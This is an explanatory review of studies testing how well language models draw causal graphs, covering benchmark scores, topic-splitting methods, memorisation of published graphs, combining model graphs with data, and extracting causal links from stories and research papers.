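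Statistical procedures did better on most of the larger graphs. GES, which searches for the graph that best fits the data, had an F1 of 91% on Alarm, 64% on Barley and 81% on Win95pts. It used 5,000 observations simulated from each reference graph, so these scores reflect plentiful, clean data, whereas a researcher who asks a language model for a graph may have no data yet.

### Splitting the variables by topic

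If models draw small graphs well and large ones badly, dividing a large graph into small ones might help. *Decomposition Does Not Help* (Babakov and Bugarín-Diz, 2026) tested this on the CausalGraphBench graphs, excluding two that the models could reproduce from memory. A program grouped variables whose descriptions had similar meanings. The language model drew a graph for each group, then looked at the groups two at a time and added arrows between them.

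The resulting graphs were much worse. The scores below are SHD divided by the number of variables, while the 2025 scores were divided by the number of arrows, so the two sets aren't comparable. The two rows for topical groups differ in the program used to compare the descriptions.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-OSS-120b | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph, one question | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.68 | 1.57 |
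| Topical groups (MiniLM) | 3.04 | 3.52 | 3.26 | 3.09 |
| Topical groups (Gemma) | 2.74 | 3.10 | 3.00 | 2.81 |

Splitting the variables into groups reduced accuracy most on large graphs, which it was meant to help. On graphs with 80 or more variables, GLM-5 scored 2.81 with one question and above 8 with either kind of grouping (lower is better). Even on graphs with fewer than ten variables, grouping worsened its score from 0.89 to about 1.5. Connecting each group only to its three or five nearest neighbours made no meaningful difference.

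Babakov and Bugarín-Diz explain that variables with similar meanings often don't cause each other. For instance, smoking, lung cancer and an X-ray result could belong to the separate topics of habits, diseases and tests, but the causal arrows run from one topic to the next. Splitting the variables by topic therefore separates causes from their effects, and the merging step has to restore the lost arrows while adding mistakes of its own.

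Missing arrows can explain only a small part of the error. A graph can't miss more arrows than the reference contains, and published graphs of this kind typically have one or two arrows per variable, so a score above 8 must consist mostly of false arrows. These probably come from the merging step, which has the same weakness as pairwise questions, on a larger scale. The model is given two groups without the variables that connect them, and draws direct arrows where the effect runs through a third group.

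The single-question results are also poor. The median graph has 21 arrows for 16 variables, so an answer with no arrows would score about 1.3, which is lower (better) than any of the four models' averages. The average number of arrows per variable may be higher than in the median graph, and a graph with many false arrows can still contain most of the true ones. But there is no evidence in these scores that newer models have solved the problem of large graphs. None of these studies tested the strongest models available by autumn 2026.

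### Are common effects harder than chains?

Some parts of a graph may be harder for models than others. According to the abstract of *CausalBN-Bench* (2026), the version that a journal has accepted, language models "struggle with collider structures but excel at chain structures". Zhou and colleagues asked models to recognise how two variables are related in a published graph, and these are the average F1 scores:

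| Relationship | Three OpenAI models | All models |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Common cause | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Common effect | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The order fits the abstract, but an F1 of 0.49 is not excellent, and the body of the paper calls the differences between the structures "not significant". The gap of 0.12 for the OpenAI models comes from only three models, all from 2024 or earlier.

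F1 also depends on how common each relationship is. Suppose a model recognises 60% of the true cases of a relationship and wrongly reports it in 20% of the other pairs. If the relationship holds in 30% of pairs, the model's F1 is 0.58. If it holds in only 10%, F1 falls to 0.35, even though the model's error rates are the same. Unless chains and common effects were equally frequent in the test, we can't tell from the scores which of the two the models understand better.

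A real difference is still plausible, because text often describes a chain in order, as in "smoking causes cancer, which shows up on an X-ray", whereas the two causes of a common effect may appear in separate articles. But a model can draw either pattern without recognising it by name, as long as it draws both of the pattern's arrows. In CausalGraphBench's smallest graphs, GPT-4o found about 61% of the true arrows when asked a single question. If it missed arrows at random, it would draw both arrows only about 37% of the time, for chains and common effects alike.

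The loss of a common effect is easy to overlook. In the rheumatology example, a graph that shows only the arrow from gout to clinic visits looks reasonable, but an analyst relying on it would see no reason to avoid studying clinic patients alone.

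## How much of the accuracy is memory of published graphs?

Language models score best on small published graphs such as Asia and Cancer, whose arrows are also the most likely to have appeared in their training data. Memory probably explains much of the near-perfect accuracy on these two. It explains less of the accuracy on other graphs, because models often recall the variables of a larger published graph but not its arrows.

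Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published the Asia graph in 1988, and Child, a graph for diagnosing heart disease in newborns, followed in 1992. The bnlearn website offers both for download, along with Cancer, Alarm and others, in files that list every variable and arrow. Researchers have reused these graphs as test cases ever since, so the same arrows appear in many papers. AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers. Even finding a graph in the training data wouldn't show that a model had memorised it, because memorisation also depends on the model's size and how often the graph appears.

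### Reciting a graph from its name

Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4 part of a published graph and asked for the rest. They used three completion tests:

- **Variables:** the model gets the dataset's name and some of the variables, and has to name the others.
- **Arrows:** the model gets the name, all the variables and some of the arrows, and has to supply the missing arrows.
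- **Both:** the model gets the name, some of the variables and the arrows among them, and has to supply everything else.

They ran each test with 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the material filled in. These are the F1 scores at 0%, where the model had only the dataset's name or, in the arrows test, the name and the list of variables:

| Graph | Number of variables | Variables test | Arrows test | Both: arrows |
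|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Asia | 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Child | 20 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Insurance | 27 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Alarm | 37 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The clearest evidence of memory is GPT-4's score of 1.00 for the variables of Alarm, a patient-monitoring system. Nobody could work out all 37 variables from the word "Alarm", so GPT-4 must have learned the list. But when it was given the full list, its F1 for the arrows was only 0.49.

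The perfect score for Cancer's arrows is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone with a little medical knowledge could draw them from the list of variables. The graph has four arrows: pollution and smoking cause cancer, and cancer causes an abnormal X-ray and shortness of breath.

Asia is more revealing because it includes a variable called "either", which is true if the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. In the published graph, the two diseases affect the X-ray and shortness of breath only through "either". Someone working from medical knowledge would more likely draw arrows directly from the diseases to the X-ray and shortness of breath. GPT-4 reproduced all eight published arrows, including the four connected to "either", which suggests that it had memorized them.

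Some of the scores are erratic. In the combined test, GPT-4's F1 for the arrows in Asia rose from 0.00 to 1.00 when the prompt supplied a quarter of the variables. On Child, its score for naming variables fell from 1.00 to 0.11 when the prompt supplied a quarter of them. A hint shouldn't make a list harder to remember, so the wording or format of the prompt probably affected the results too.

Babakov and colleagues ran a similar check on the 35 graphs in CausalGraphBench. They told each model only where a graph came from and asked it to list the variables. If the list was about the right length and covered most of the true variables, they also asked for the arrows. GPT-4o showed clear signs of having memorized three graphs (Cancer, Asia and Alarm), Llama 3.3 70B showed them for two (Cancer and Asia), and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B showed them for none.

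Both larger models reproduced the Cancer graph exactly. On Alarm, GPT-4o drew 46 arrows, which is the right number, but the published error count implies that only 13 were correct. The paper reports an F-score of 0.63 for Alarm, but that score seems to include credit for arrows the model correctly left out. Without that credit, F1 would be about 0.28.

On Asia, each model drew four correct arrows and missed four, which could reflect complete rather than partial memory of the original graph. CausalGraphBench uses a version of Asia without the variable "either", in which the diseases point directly to the X-ray and to shortness of breath. This version shares exactly four arrows with the original, so a model that recited the original perfectly would get the same result if the scoring ignored arrows involving "either".

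GPT-5-nano, a newer but small model, shows the same pattern. Tench and Demeester (2026) report in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery* that it reproduced the Asia network from memory almost perfectly, but matched only two of 15 arrows on a second network and none on Property, a graph about property investment. For Alarm, it returned an empty list.

### Does memory raise the scores?

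A model that can recite a graph when someone names it may not reproduce it when asked an ordinary causal question. Babakov and colleagues therefore looked at the graphs GPT-4o drew when given clear variable names and a description of the subject, but not the source. On the two small graphs it seemed to know, it made 0.06 errors per true arrow, compared with 0.80 on other graphs of up to ten variables. Llama 3.3's error rates were 0.06 and 0.99. But on Alarm, GPT-4o made 1.43 errors per true arrow, more than its average of 0.98 on other graphs with 35 to 55 variables.

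Memory of published graphs may not explain the whole gap on small graphs. Only two graphs showed signs of having been memorized, and both are teaching examples that a model could mostly build from general knowledge.

Srivastava and colleagues instead looked for graphs that GPT-4 couldn't have seen. They tested a version of the model whose training data ended in 2021 on four graphs from later research. One covers Alzheimer's disease, two cover COVID-19 (its effects on the lungs and its wider complications), and one covers bus delays in Sweden. They had GPT-4 draw each graph with the breadth-first search, which works outward from the root causes.

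| Graph | Variables | True arrows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, lungs | 11 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Alzheimer's | 11 | 19 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Swedish buses | 11 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63 | 138 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The same method had an F1 of 0.93 on Asia. For the Alzheimer's graph, the paper's text gives 0.54, but its table gives 0.56. The table's figures imply that nine of the 13 arrows GPT-4 drew were correct, so it had some success even on a graph it hadn't seen. On the lung graph, it drew ten arrows, nine of them correct, but missed the graph's other 11.

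Srivastava and colleagues treat the fall from 0.93 to 0.54 as a sign that the older scores were inflated. That is plausible, but the graphs also differ in difficulty. The Alzheimer's graph has three more variables than Asia and more than twice as many arrows, and some of its variables are technical, such as the slice number of a brain scan.

*Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* found no such fall with GPT-4o-mini. It compares two familiar methods with a new one, GoT-CD, in which the model proposes three complete graphs. A fixed formula picks the best two, the model merges and edits them, and a program removes any loops. These are the F1 scores from one run of each method:

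| Method | Asia | Alzheimer's | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Outward from root causes | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| GoT-CD | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

Two of the three methods scored slightly higher on the Alzheimer's graph than on Asia. Over repeated runs, GoT-CD averaged 0.66 on Asia and 0.69 on Alzheimer's. All three methods did badly on Child, although it has been public since 1992. These results show that a graph's age is a poor guide to how well a model will draw it. They don't refute the result for GPT-4, because GPT-4o-mini may be too small to have memorised much and it came out after the Alzheimer's graph.

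### What a low memory score leaves open

GPT-4 scored close to zero on most of the completion tests for the four newer graphs. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't conclusively rule out memorisation. The scores for the arrows test are also suspiciously low. GPT-4 received all 11 variables of the Alzheimer's graph and scored 0.00, although the breadth-first search found nine correct arrows using the same model. About three of 19 arrows drawn at random would be correct. GPT-4 probably gave no usable answer, perhaps because it didn't recognise the dataset's name. If so, the contrast between 1.00 on Asia and 0.00 on Alzheimer's exaggerates the role of memory.

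A low score also doesn't rule out memory of individual arrows, because a new graph can contain facts from the model's training data. GPT-4 can't have copied the Alzheimer's graph, but that data surely included the fact that ageing affects the brain.

Another way to test for memory is to disguise a published graph. In one experiment in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors* (Lyu, Turcan and colleagues, 2025), replacing the variable names in the Asia graph with meaningless aliases cut one method's F1 from 0.94 to 0.62. But meaningless names also stop a model from reasoning about what the variables are, so a drop like this doesn't show whether the model was relying on memory or reasoning.

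Rewording the variables is a fairer test for memorisation because it keeps their meaning. *DMCD* (2026) replaced the variable names with neutral labels and rewrote the descriptions. It also prompted the model to complete sentences from the papers its test graphs came from, and to identify those papers. It reports no evidence that memorised graphs explained its results.

*Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) reached the same conclusion by giving a model only the variable names or only their descriptions. With names alone, the structural Hamming distance (SHD) was about 27 on Child, which has 25 arrows, and about 44 on Alarm, which has 46. The model should have done much better if it had memorised these graphs. But it produced almost perfect graphs of the smallest networks from names alone, so the test can't rule out that it had memorised those.

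Kitson and Constantinou (2026) made the largest attempt at disguise in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, which covers 26 published graphs with 8 to 70 variables. In the Asia graph, for example, they renamed the variable "asia" to "endemic_travel" and called the subject "respiratory_diagnosis". Claude Opus 4.6 could see the published graph when it wrote the new names and descriptions, so the new text may contain hints about the arrows. When Kitson and Constantinou later asked Claude Opus 4.5 to identify the disguised graphs, it still found several recognisable, including Asia and Alarm.

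One study found almost no relationship between how recognisable a graph was and how much accuracy improved when the models' answers were combined with data. This is weak evidence against memorisation because it concerns the improvement, not the accuracy of the models' own graphs. If a model had memorised a graph, its answer would already be good and data would add little.

### How far experts agree on the newer graphs

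Models are less likely to have memorized the newer graphs, but the reference answers for these graphs are less certain. Five experts contributed to the Alzheimer's graph, and the final version kept each arrow that at least two of them supported. An arrow could count as true even if three experts rejected it, and an arrow that only one expert drew counts as false. The experts' individual graphs differed substantially in the original study. The experts themselves might not have scored near 1.00 on the test, so it's hard to say how much of GPT-4's shortfall was error and how much was reasonable disagreement.

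The two COVID-19 graphs came from repeated workshops with 7 to 12 experts, followed by an independent review. This process produces agreement but doesn't prove that the graphs are correct.

Nobody knows the full graph for the Swedish buses. Experts listed ten arrows that should be present and ten that should be absent, and left the rest undecided. GPT-4's scores imply that it drew 16 arrows, of which four counted as correct and 12 as false. Since the experts had ruled out only ten, at least two of the 12 "false" arrows must have been ones they hadn't judged.

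### Combining the model's graph with data

Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether data could make up for what the model didn't know. They had GPT-4 draw a graph, then ran the PC algorithm on data without letting it remove any line GPT-4 had drawn or change its direction. The figures below are for the Alzheimer's graph, with the numbers of arrows calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Arrows drawn | Correct, out of 19 | F1 |
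|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 13 | 9 | 0.56 |
| PC algorithm alone | 20 | 10 | 0.51 |
| Combined | 26 | 15 | 0.67 |

With a different statistical test for independence, the combined method reached 0.73. It found more true arrows than either method alone, but it also had 11 false ones. These included any false arrows GPT-4 had drawn, because the algorithm couldn't delete them. On the 63-variable COVID-19 graph, combining the two methods barely helped, and F1 stayed below 0.10.

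The data for this comparison were simulated from the reference graph. If an arrow in that graph is wrong about the disease, the simulated data will still support it. An improvement measured on real patient data would be more convincing.

Kitson and Constantinou got a similar benefit by averaging. They collected 18 answers per graph from three inexpensive models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini) and combined them with graphs that three statistical algorithms had inferred from simulated data, giving the models and the algorithms equal weight. Average F1 was 0.76 for the combination, compared with about 0.66 for the algorithms and 0.57 for the language models. The combination beat the better of its two sources on 22 of the 26 graphs.

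The algorithms detected 80% of the true connections, and the language models detected only 60%. But when the models found a connection, they got its direction right 96% of the time, compared with 77% for the algorithms. The direction is often clear from what the variables mean, even when the data don't determine it.

Of the language models' false arrows in the study, about 31% joined a cause to an indirect effect, 30% joined two variables with a common cause, and only 7% were true arrows drawn backwards. This supports the idea that shortcuts account for many false arrows, even when a model sees all the variables at once. Someone checking a model's graph therefore has more reason to question whether an arrow belongs there than which way it points.

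Poor data can make a good graph worse. The Graph-of-Thoughts study added information from only 100 observations to GoT-CD. F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.33 on Child, but fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on Asia and from 0.76 to 0.56 on Alzheimer's.

### Newer models and fresh tests

Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew a good graph of airport delays with no published version to remember, but newer models do much worse when they have to rely on data. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 tried to recover computer-generated causal systems and could run experiments on them. Working from the raw data, it scored an F1 of 22.9%. Random guessing scored 23.6% with the correct number of arrows provided and 16.9% without it. The benchmark's designers advise caution about these results until they have adjusted the test. The low score is still consistent with GPT-4 Turbo's large drop in accuracy when made-up words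 replaced the real variable names.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CausalArena* that a public test set can become training data for later models. To delay this, they are publishing half of their 1,200 causal systems now and holding back the rest for later rounds. Researchers can also add new systems without changing the scoring. So far, the collection has been used to test only programs that infer graphs from data, so it has no scores for language models. No fixed method performed best on every type of system, which is another reason not to rely on a handful of famous graphs.

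### When recall is good enough

Srivastava and colleagues note that most scientific studies combine familiar variables with new ones, and that a model that only remembered facts (a "causal parrot") could still save a scientist time on the familiar part.

Remembering a published graph is different from remembering the facts. In the Cancer graph, smoking leads to shortness of breath only through cancer. In the Asia graph, smoking also causes bronchitis, which causes shortness of breath without any cancer. If the Asia graph is right, the Cancer graph should have a direct arrow from smoking to shortness of breath, because bronchitis isn't among its variables. A model that recites the Cancer graph gets a perfect score even though it leaves that arrow out.

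Models can also omit an arrow that specialists consider established. In the Alzheimer's graph, a patient's sex affects their score on a cognitive test only through brain volume. The arrow from sex to brain volume appeared in just one of the 15 candidate graphs that GPT-4o-mini proposed for GoT-CD, and in none of the five final graphs. It is only one of the 19 arrows in the reference graph, but all five final graphs led to the conclusion that sex had no detectable effect on the score, whereas the reference graph gives a clear negative effect.

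A model has no reliable text to remember when a claim is new. Roy and Parbhoo report that even leading models did significantly worse on CausalProbe-2024, a test whose causal questions came from news that the models hadn't seen in training. The new questions may also have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

Suppose a laboratory discovers a blood protein and asks a model to add it to the Alzheimer's graph. The model's arrow from age to brain volume would be based on decades of research. Its arrow from the new protein to brain volume could only be a guess from similar proteins, but the two arrows would look the same in the finished diagram. If the model drew no arrow from the protein, that might mean only that nobody has studied the question yet.

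## Can models recover the causal graph of a text?

To recover the causal graph of a text, a model has to find the variables and causal arrows that the text states or implies, rather than draw them from general knowledge. Given a paper on a newly discovered protein, a model could draw the arrows correctly even if it had never read about the protein before. The model usually gets no list of variables, and what it already knows about the subject can mislead it. If an article claims that coffee causes lung cancer, the article's graph should include that arrow even if the claim is false, so a graph can match its source perfectly and still be wrong about the world.

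### How "after" becomes a false arrow

Take this invented passage:

> A clinic moved to a new building in March. After the move, missed appointments fell by a third. The clinic had also begun texting patients a reminder the day before each visit, and the reminders cut missed appointments. A sister clinic sent the same reminders but did not move, and its missed appointments fell by just as much.

A reader who takes "after" to mean "because of" draws one arrow too many:

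| Arrow | Basis in the passage | Graph of the passage | Misread graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| reminders→missed appointments | "the reminders cut missed appointments" | yes | yes |
| new building→missed appointments | "After the move" | no | yes |

The misread graph has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 1. A manager who trusted this graph might pay for new buildings at other clinics. The last sentence of the text is good evidence against the false arrow, but a model can use it only by connecting it with a claim two sentences earlier.

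Order of mention can cause a different mistake. The sentence "Missed appointments fell because the clinic sent reminders" mentions the effect first, so a reader who assumes that texts name causes first would draw the arrow backwards.

### Finding single links

Anuyah and colleagues tested the smallest version of the task on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using passages from 12 datasets. In the detection test, the model decides whether a short passage contains a causal link. In the extraction test, every passage contains at least one link, and the model copies out the phrases for the cause and the effect.

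Causal links in the passages can be explicit, marked by a word such as "caused", or implicit. They can also sit within one sentence or span several. "The patient has an infection. His temperature rose" contains an implicit link across two sentences. "The clinic moved. Missed appointments fell" has the same form but isn't causal, so a reader can't tell the two pairs apart from the wording alone and has to know that infections cause fever.

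The annotators accepted only links that a passage presents as fact. They labelled reported claims such as "Scientists believe X causes Y" as non-causal, and did the same when in doubt. A model that drew an arrow for every claim in a cautiously worded article would score poorly, although many people would want those arrows in the graph.

The 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 had the best detection score, averaging 49.57% over the four kinds of link. Anuyah and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that models do best on explicit links within one sentence and much worse on the other kinds. The table gives, in order, the summary score averaged here over the 13 models, the 70B model's accuracy when told to think step by step, and the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, all as percentages.

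| Kind of link | Items | Summary score, 13 models | Accuracy, 70B model | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, one sentence | 729 | 22.7 | 65.2 | 52 |
| Implicit, one sentence | 321 | 32.8 | 75.7 | 69 |
| Explicit, across sentences | 125 | 23.2 | 67.2 | 72 |
| Implicit, across sentences | 43 | 16.3 | 83.7 | 51 |

For links within a single sentence, 12 of the 13 models had a higher summary score when the link was implicit than when it was explicit. This is probably because the non-causal items in the explicit set also contain causal words, as in "The cause of the rash is unknown". A model that reacts to the word "cause" will wrongly find a causal link there, and the implicit set has fewer such items.

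The results for implicit links across sentences are contradictory. All 13 models had a lower summary score on these than on implicit links within a sentence, and the 70B model scored 34%. Yet its accuracy on the same 43 items was 84%, the highest in its column and far above the 51% it would get by giving the same answer every time. It's unclear how the summary score follows from accuracies like these. The model's accuracy also fell to about 60% when the prompt included solved examples. 43 items are too few to support a firm conclusion in either direction.

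Many of the low scores also reflect missing answers. With the simplest prompt, a small DeepSeek model gave usable answers to only 74 of the 729 explicit single-sentence items, and 59% of those answers were correct. The 70B model had the best detection score but an extraction score of 2.46%, because it often reached its token limit before answering.

The best extraction score was 47.12%, from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. These are the average scores of the 13 models, calculated from the published figures:

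| Kind of link | One cause-effect pair | Several pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, one sentence | 28.6 | 10.2 |
| Implicit, one sentence | 26.4 | 13.4 |
| Explicit, across sentences | 39.2 | 18.5 |
| Implicit, across sentences | 44.8 | 37.2 |

Models' average extraction score fell when a passage contained several causal pairs. For explicit links within one sentence, every model scored lower. Crossing a sentence boundary didn't lower the average extraction score, although it did lower the average for detecting implicit links. The effect of several pairs matters for drawing graphs because there is little need to graph a text with only one causal link.

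The best extractor, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, erred mostly by missing causal relations. It gave the correct pair in 45.6% of cases, missed the relation in 35.7%, and swapped cause and effect in 4.1%. The human annotators detected about 95% of the causal links.

### Stories that mislead the model

A longer text gives a model more chances to fall back on shortcuts. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested for two of them, relying on the order of mention and on prior belief, in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*. They had a language model turn a chain of events into a story, with about one sentence per causal link. They then gave a model only the story and asked whether one event caused another, directly or indirectly. Most of the roughly 2,500 artificial stories came from chains of 4 to 20 events.

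Graduate students given 450 of the stories and the list of events rebuilt the exact chain at least 97% of the time, so vague writing can't explain a model's mistakes.

Yamin and colleagues told some stories forwards and others backwards to test the effect of the order in which events are mentioned. In one story, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The backward version still states every link explicitly, but it starts with the fundraiser, which "was made possible because of" the tasting, and then says the tasting resulted from the exhibition.

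GPT-4o was close to perfect on forward stories and much worse on backward ones, where it often took the event mentioned first as the cause. Neither telling it to think step by step nor giving it solved examples helped noticeably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters had the same weakness.

To test the effect of prior belief, Yamin and colleagues wrote stories whose causal links contradict common sense. In one, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually happy. The job therefore led to her happiness in the story, but a model that answers from general knowledge will say it didn't. These stories mention causes before their effects, so order of mention can't explain the errors.

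A second set of stories used causal links from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from the web. About 5% of its links contradicted what GPT-4o had learned in training. A model wrote new sentences for some stories, while others joined sentences from the original web pages. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in percent.

| Story | Asked directly | Step by step | From its own graph alone |
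|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences, fits prior belief | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| New sentences, contradicts it | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Web sentences, fits prior belief | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Web sentences, contradicts it | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

GPT-4o's direct answers were right only about half the time when a story made of sentences from the web contradicted its beliefs. Models have the opposite problem with new subjects, where they have no prior beliefs to rely on. Prior beliefs do the most damage when a text reports a surprising discovery, which is also when a reader most needs an accurate causal graph.

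However, some of the web stories are poor tests. One is meant to convey a causal chain from bankruptcy to bad credit to rejection to anger. But its first sentence describes a bully whose anger comes from personal rejection, and the next two are about rejected loan applications. A model that understood the text well could deny that bankruptcy caused the bully's anger and be marked wrong.

**Answering from the graph alone.** The last column of the table shows the results when GPT-4o turned the story into a causal chain and a program answered each question by following the arrows. This nearly removed the effect of prior belief and raised accuracy on the artificial backward stories by about 50%, to the level of the forward ones. The gain on backward stories disappeared when GPT-4o answered the question itself, using both its graph and the story. Yamin and colleagues suggest that building the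 graph forces the model to work through the whole story, and that seeing the story again leads it to take the shortcut again. Writing out a graph first also helped on Corr2Cause, even though the model answered the final question itself.

The format of the graph probably explains part of the gain. In the CauseNet experiments, the prompt listed all the events and required a single chain containing all of them. Each event in a chain causes all the later ones, so the model could not answer that two events were unrelated, even when its prior belief suggested they were. The contradictory stories also told events in causal order, so a model could get a perfect score by listing the events in the order it read them. This shortcut can't explain the success on backward stories, which suggests that GPT-4o did use the causal links in the text when it built a chain.

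Real texts rarely form a single causal chain. Yamin and colleagues also wrote stories with common causes and common effects, and models did only slightly worse on these than on chains. But drawing the graph first did not clearly improve results on the CauseNet stories of this kind. The evidence that this method helps therefore comes mainly from tasks where the model already has the variables and only has to put them in order.

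The shortcuts caused more errors in longer stories. GPT-4o's direct answers stayed accurate on long forward stories that matched its prior knowledge, but on stories that were backward or contradicted that knowledge, accuracy tended to fall as the number of events grew. Answers from the extracted graph usually stayed accurate as stories got longer.

The newest model in the study, GPT-5 Thinking at its high reasoning setting, performed equally well on forward and backward stories. It also did much better than the other models on artificial stories that contradicted prior belief. Larger size did not bring the same improvement, as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse on those stories than the Llama models. Yamin and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and the smallest Llama model on the CauseNet stories, so it's unknown whether GPT-5's improvement extends to sentences from real web pages.

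### Whole research papers

Unlike the stories, research papers seldom name every event and state every link. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, ReCITE, built from 292 open-access papers. Each paper contains one main causal loop diagram, a type of causal graph that shows feedback between parts of a system. These graphs can contain loops, and 90.4% of them have at least one. The most common fields are environmental science and engineering.

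The papers average about 40,500 characters and range from 684 to 171,141. Their graphs average 25 variables and 37 arrows, and the largest have 140 variables and 205 arrows. Economics students transcribed the diagrams by hand. A second person also transcribed 37 of them, and the two versions agreed almost perfectly (F1 of 0.984). This confirms that the students copied the diagrams accurately, but not that another expert reading the same paper would draw the same diagram.

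Language models then removed the figures, references and appendices from the text, along with anything that would reveal the answer, such as a table listing every arrow. The model being tested received the remaining text. It was also told how many variables to find, because the same paper could support a graph with five broad variables or fifty narrow ones.

**How ReCITE counts a match.** A model may write "rainfall" where the paper's diagram has "annual precipitation", so a program can't simply compare names. Saklad and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge each variable and arrow:

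- For precision, an item earns credit if it matches either the reference graph or the text. An arrow that the text supports therefore counts even if the paper's authors didn't draw it.
- For recall, only the reference graph matters, and missing a central item costs more than missing a minor one.

Items that match loosely, or are broader or narrower than the reference, can earn partial credit. The main F1 score combines variables and arrows. Saklad and colleagues also report a stricter score for arrows alone, which compares them only with the reference graph and weights them all equally. In another test, they gave the models the exact names of all the variables so a program could check the arrows without a judge.

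| Model | Main F1 | Arrows only, strict F1 | Arrows only, names given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.297 | 0.551 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.510 | 0.253 | 0.520 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.501 | 0.275 | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.460 | 0.226 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.386 | 0.173 | 0.332 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.266 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score in all three columns. Its strict precision for arrows was 0.350 and its recall was 0.283. On a graph with 37 arrows, it would draw about 30, and ten or eleven of those would be in the paper's diagram. Its average structural Hamming distance (SHD), where lower is better, was 47.0, while an empty graph would score about 37.

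Across the models, 85–90% of the arrows had some support in the text, but only 17–33% matched the reference graph. The models rarely reversed the direction of a connection they had found (under 1.1% of matched arrows). Someone who checked each arrow by looking for a supporting sentence would therefore approve most of them, even though the graph differs greatly from the one the researchers drew.

Saklad and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is causal reasoning, not finding the variables, because giving models the variable names raised the best F1 only from 0.535 to 0.551. But the first score includes variables and gives credit for support in the text, while the second covers only arrows in the reference graph. The strict score without the names is a closer comparison, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.297 on that score to 0.551 with the names. All the models in the table improved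 by a similar factor or more. The comparison still isn't exact, because a judge matched the names in one case and a program matched them in the other.

When it wasn't given the variables' names, Claude Opus 4.5 found about 60% of the variables. A model can only draw an arrow correctly if it has found the variables at both ends, and if it missed variables at random, it would have both ends of only about 36% of the arrows. So finding the variables is a large part of the problem, although the model still missed almost half the arrows when it was given every name.

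The ten models that Saklad and colleagues tested recovered causal graphs less accurately when the text left out more of the variables. DeepSeek-R1 labelled each paper's variables as explicit, implicit or absent from the text, and the papers were then grouped by the share of variables that were explicit or implicit. For every model, F1 was about half as high in the group with the lowest share as in the group with the highest, and the models struggled even with the highest group.

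This measure is based only on whether the text mentions each variable. A paper that mentions rainfall and harvests but never connects them would still count as fully explicit, so the result doesn't show how much stating a link outright helps. Part of the drop is also unavoidable, because no reader can reliably name a variable that the text never mentions. On average, 12.3% of the variables were absent from the text. If these were spread at random, about 23% of the arrows would have at least one end missing.

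The length of the text and the size of the graph had little effect on accuracy. Average F1 differed by no more than 0.03 between the shortest and longest quarters of the texts for nine of the ten models, and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the long ones. Graphs with more arrows were slightly harder. Loops made almost no difference, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 0.535 on graphs with loops and 0.534 on the 28 without. Large graphs were a much bigger problem for models that worked from general knowledge.

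Memorization of the papers doesn't seem to explain the scores. Saklad and colleagues compared how three models with different training cutoffs scored on older papers and on 35 published in 2024 or later. Two models scored slightly higher on papers published after their cutoff and one scored lower, but no difference was statistically significant.

The exact scores depend on the judge. Four candidate judges largely agreed on which graphs were better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.91, but scores from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash differed by about 0.12, more than the gap between the best and seventh-best models. Agreement among language models also doesn't prove that an expert would judge the graphs the same way.

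The newest models tested in ReCITE came out in late 2025, and none of these three studies tested a model released in 2026. Saklad and colleagues also used a single request with no examples, so a better procedure might raise the scores.

One paper in the test, about livelihoods in China's Qinba Mountains, shows how hard it can be to decide what a text implies. Its diagram has arrows from rainfall, sunshine and arable land to total grain output. The most relevant passage calls land and climate fundamental to agriculture, and says the researchers chose these three variables to represent the county's natural capital. The passage doesn't mention grain output, but Saklad and colleagues consider it an explicit description of the three arrows.

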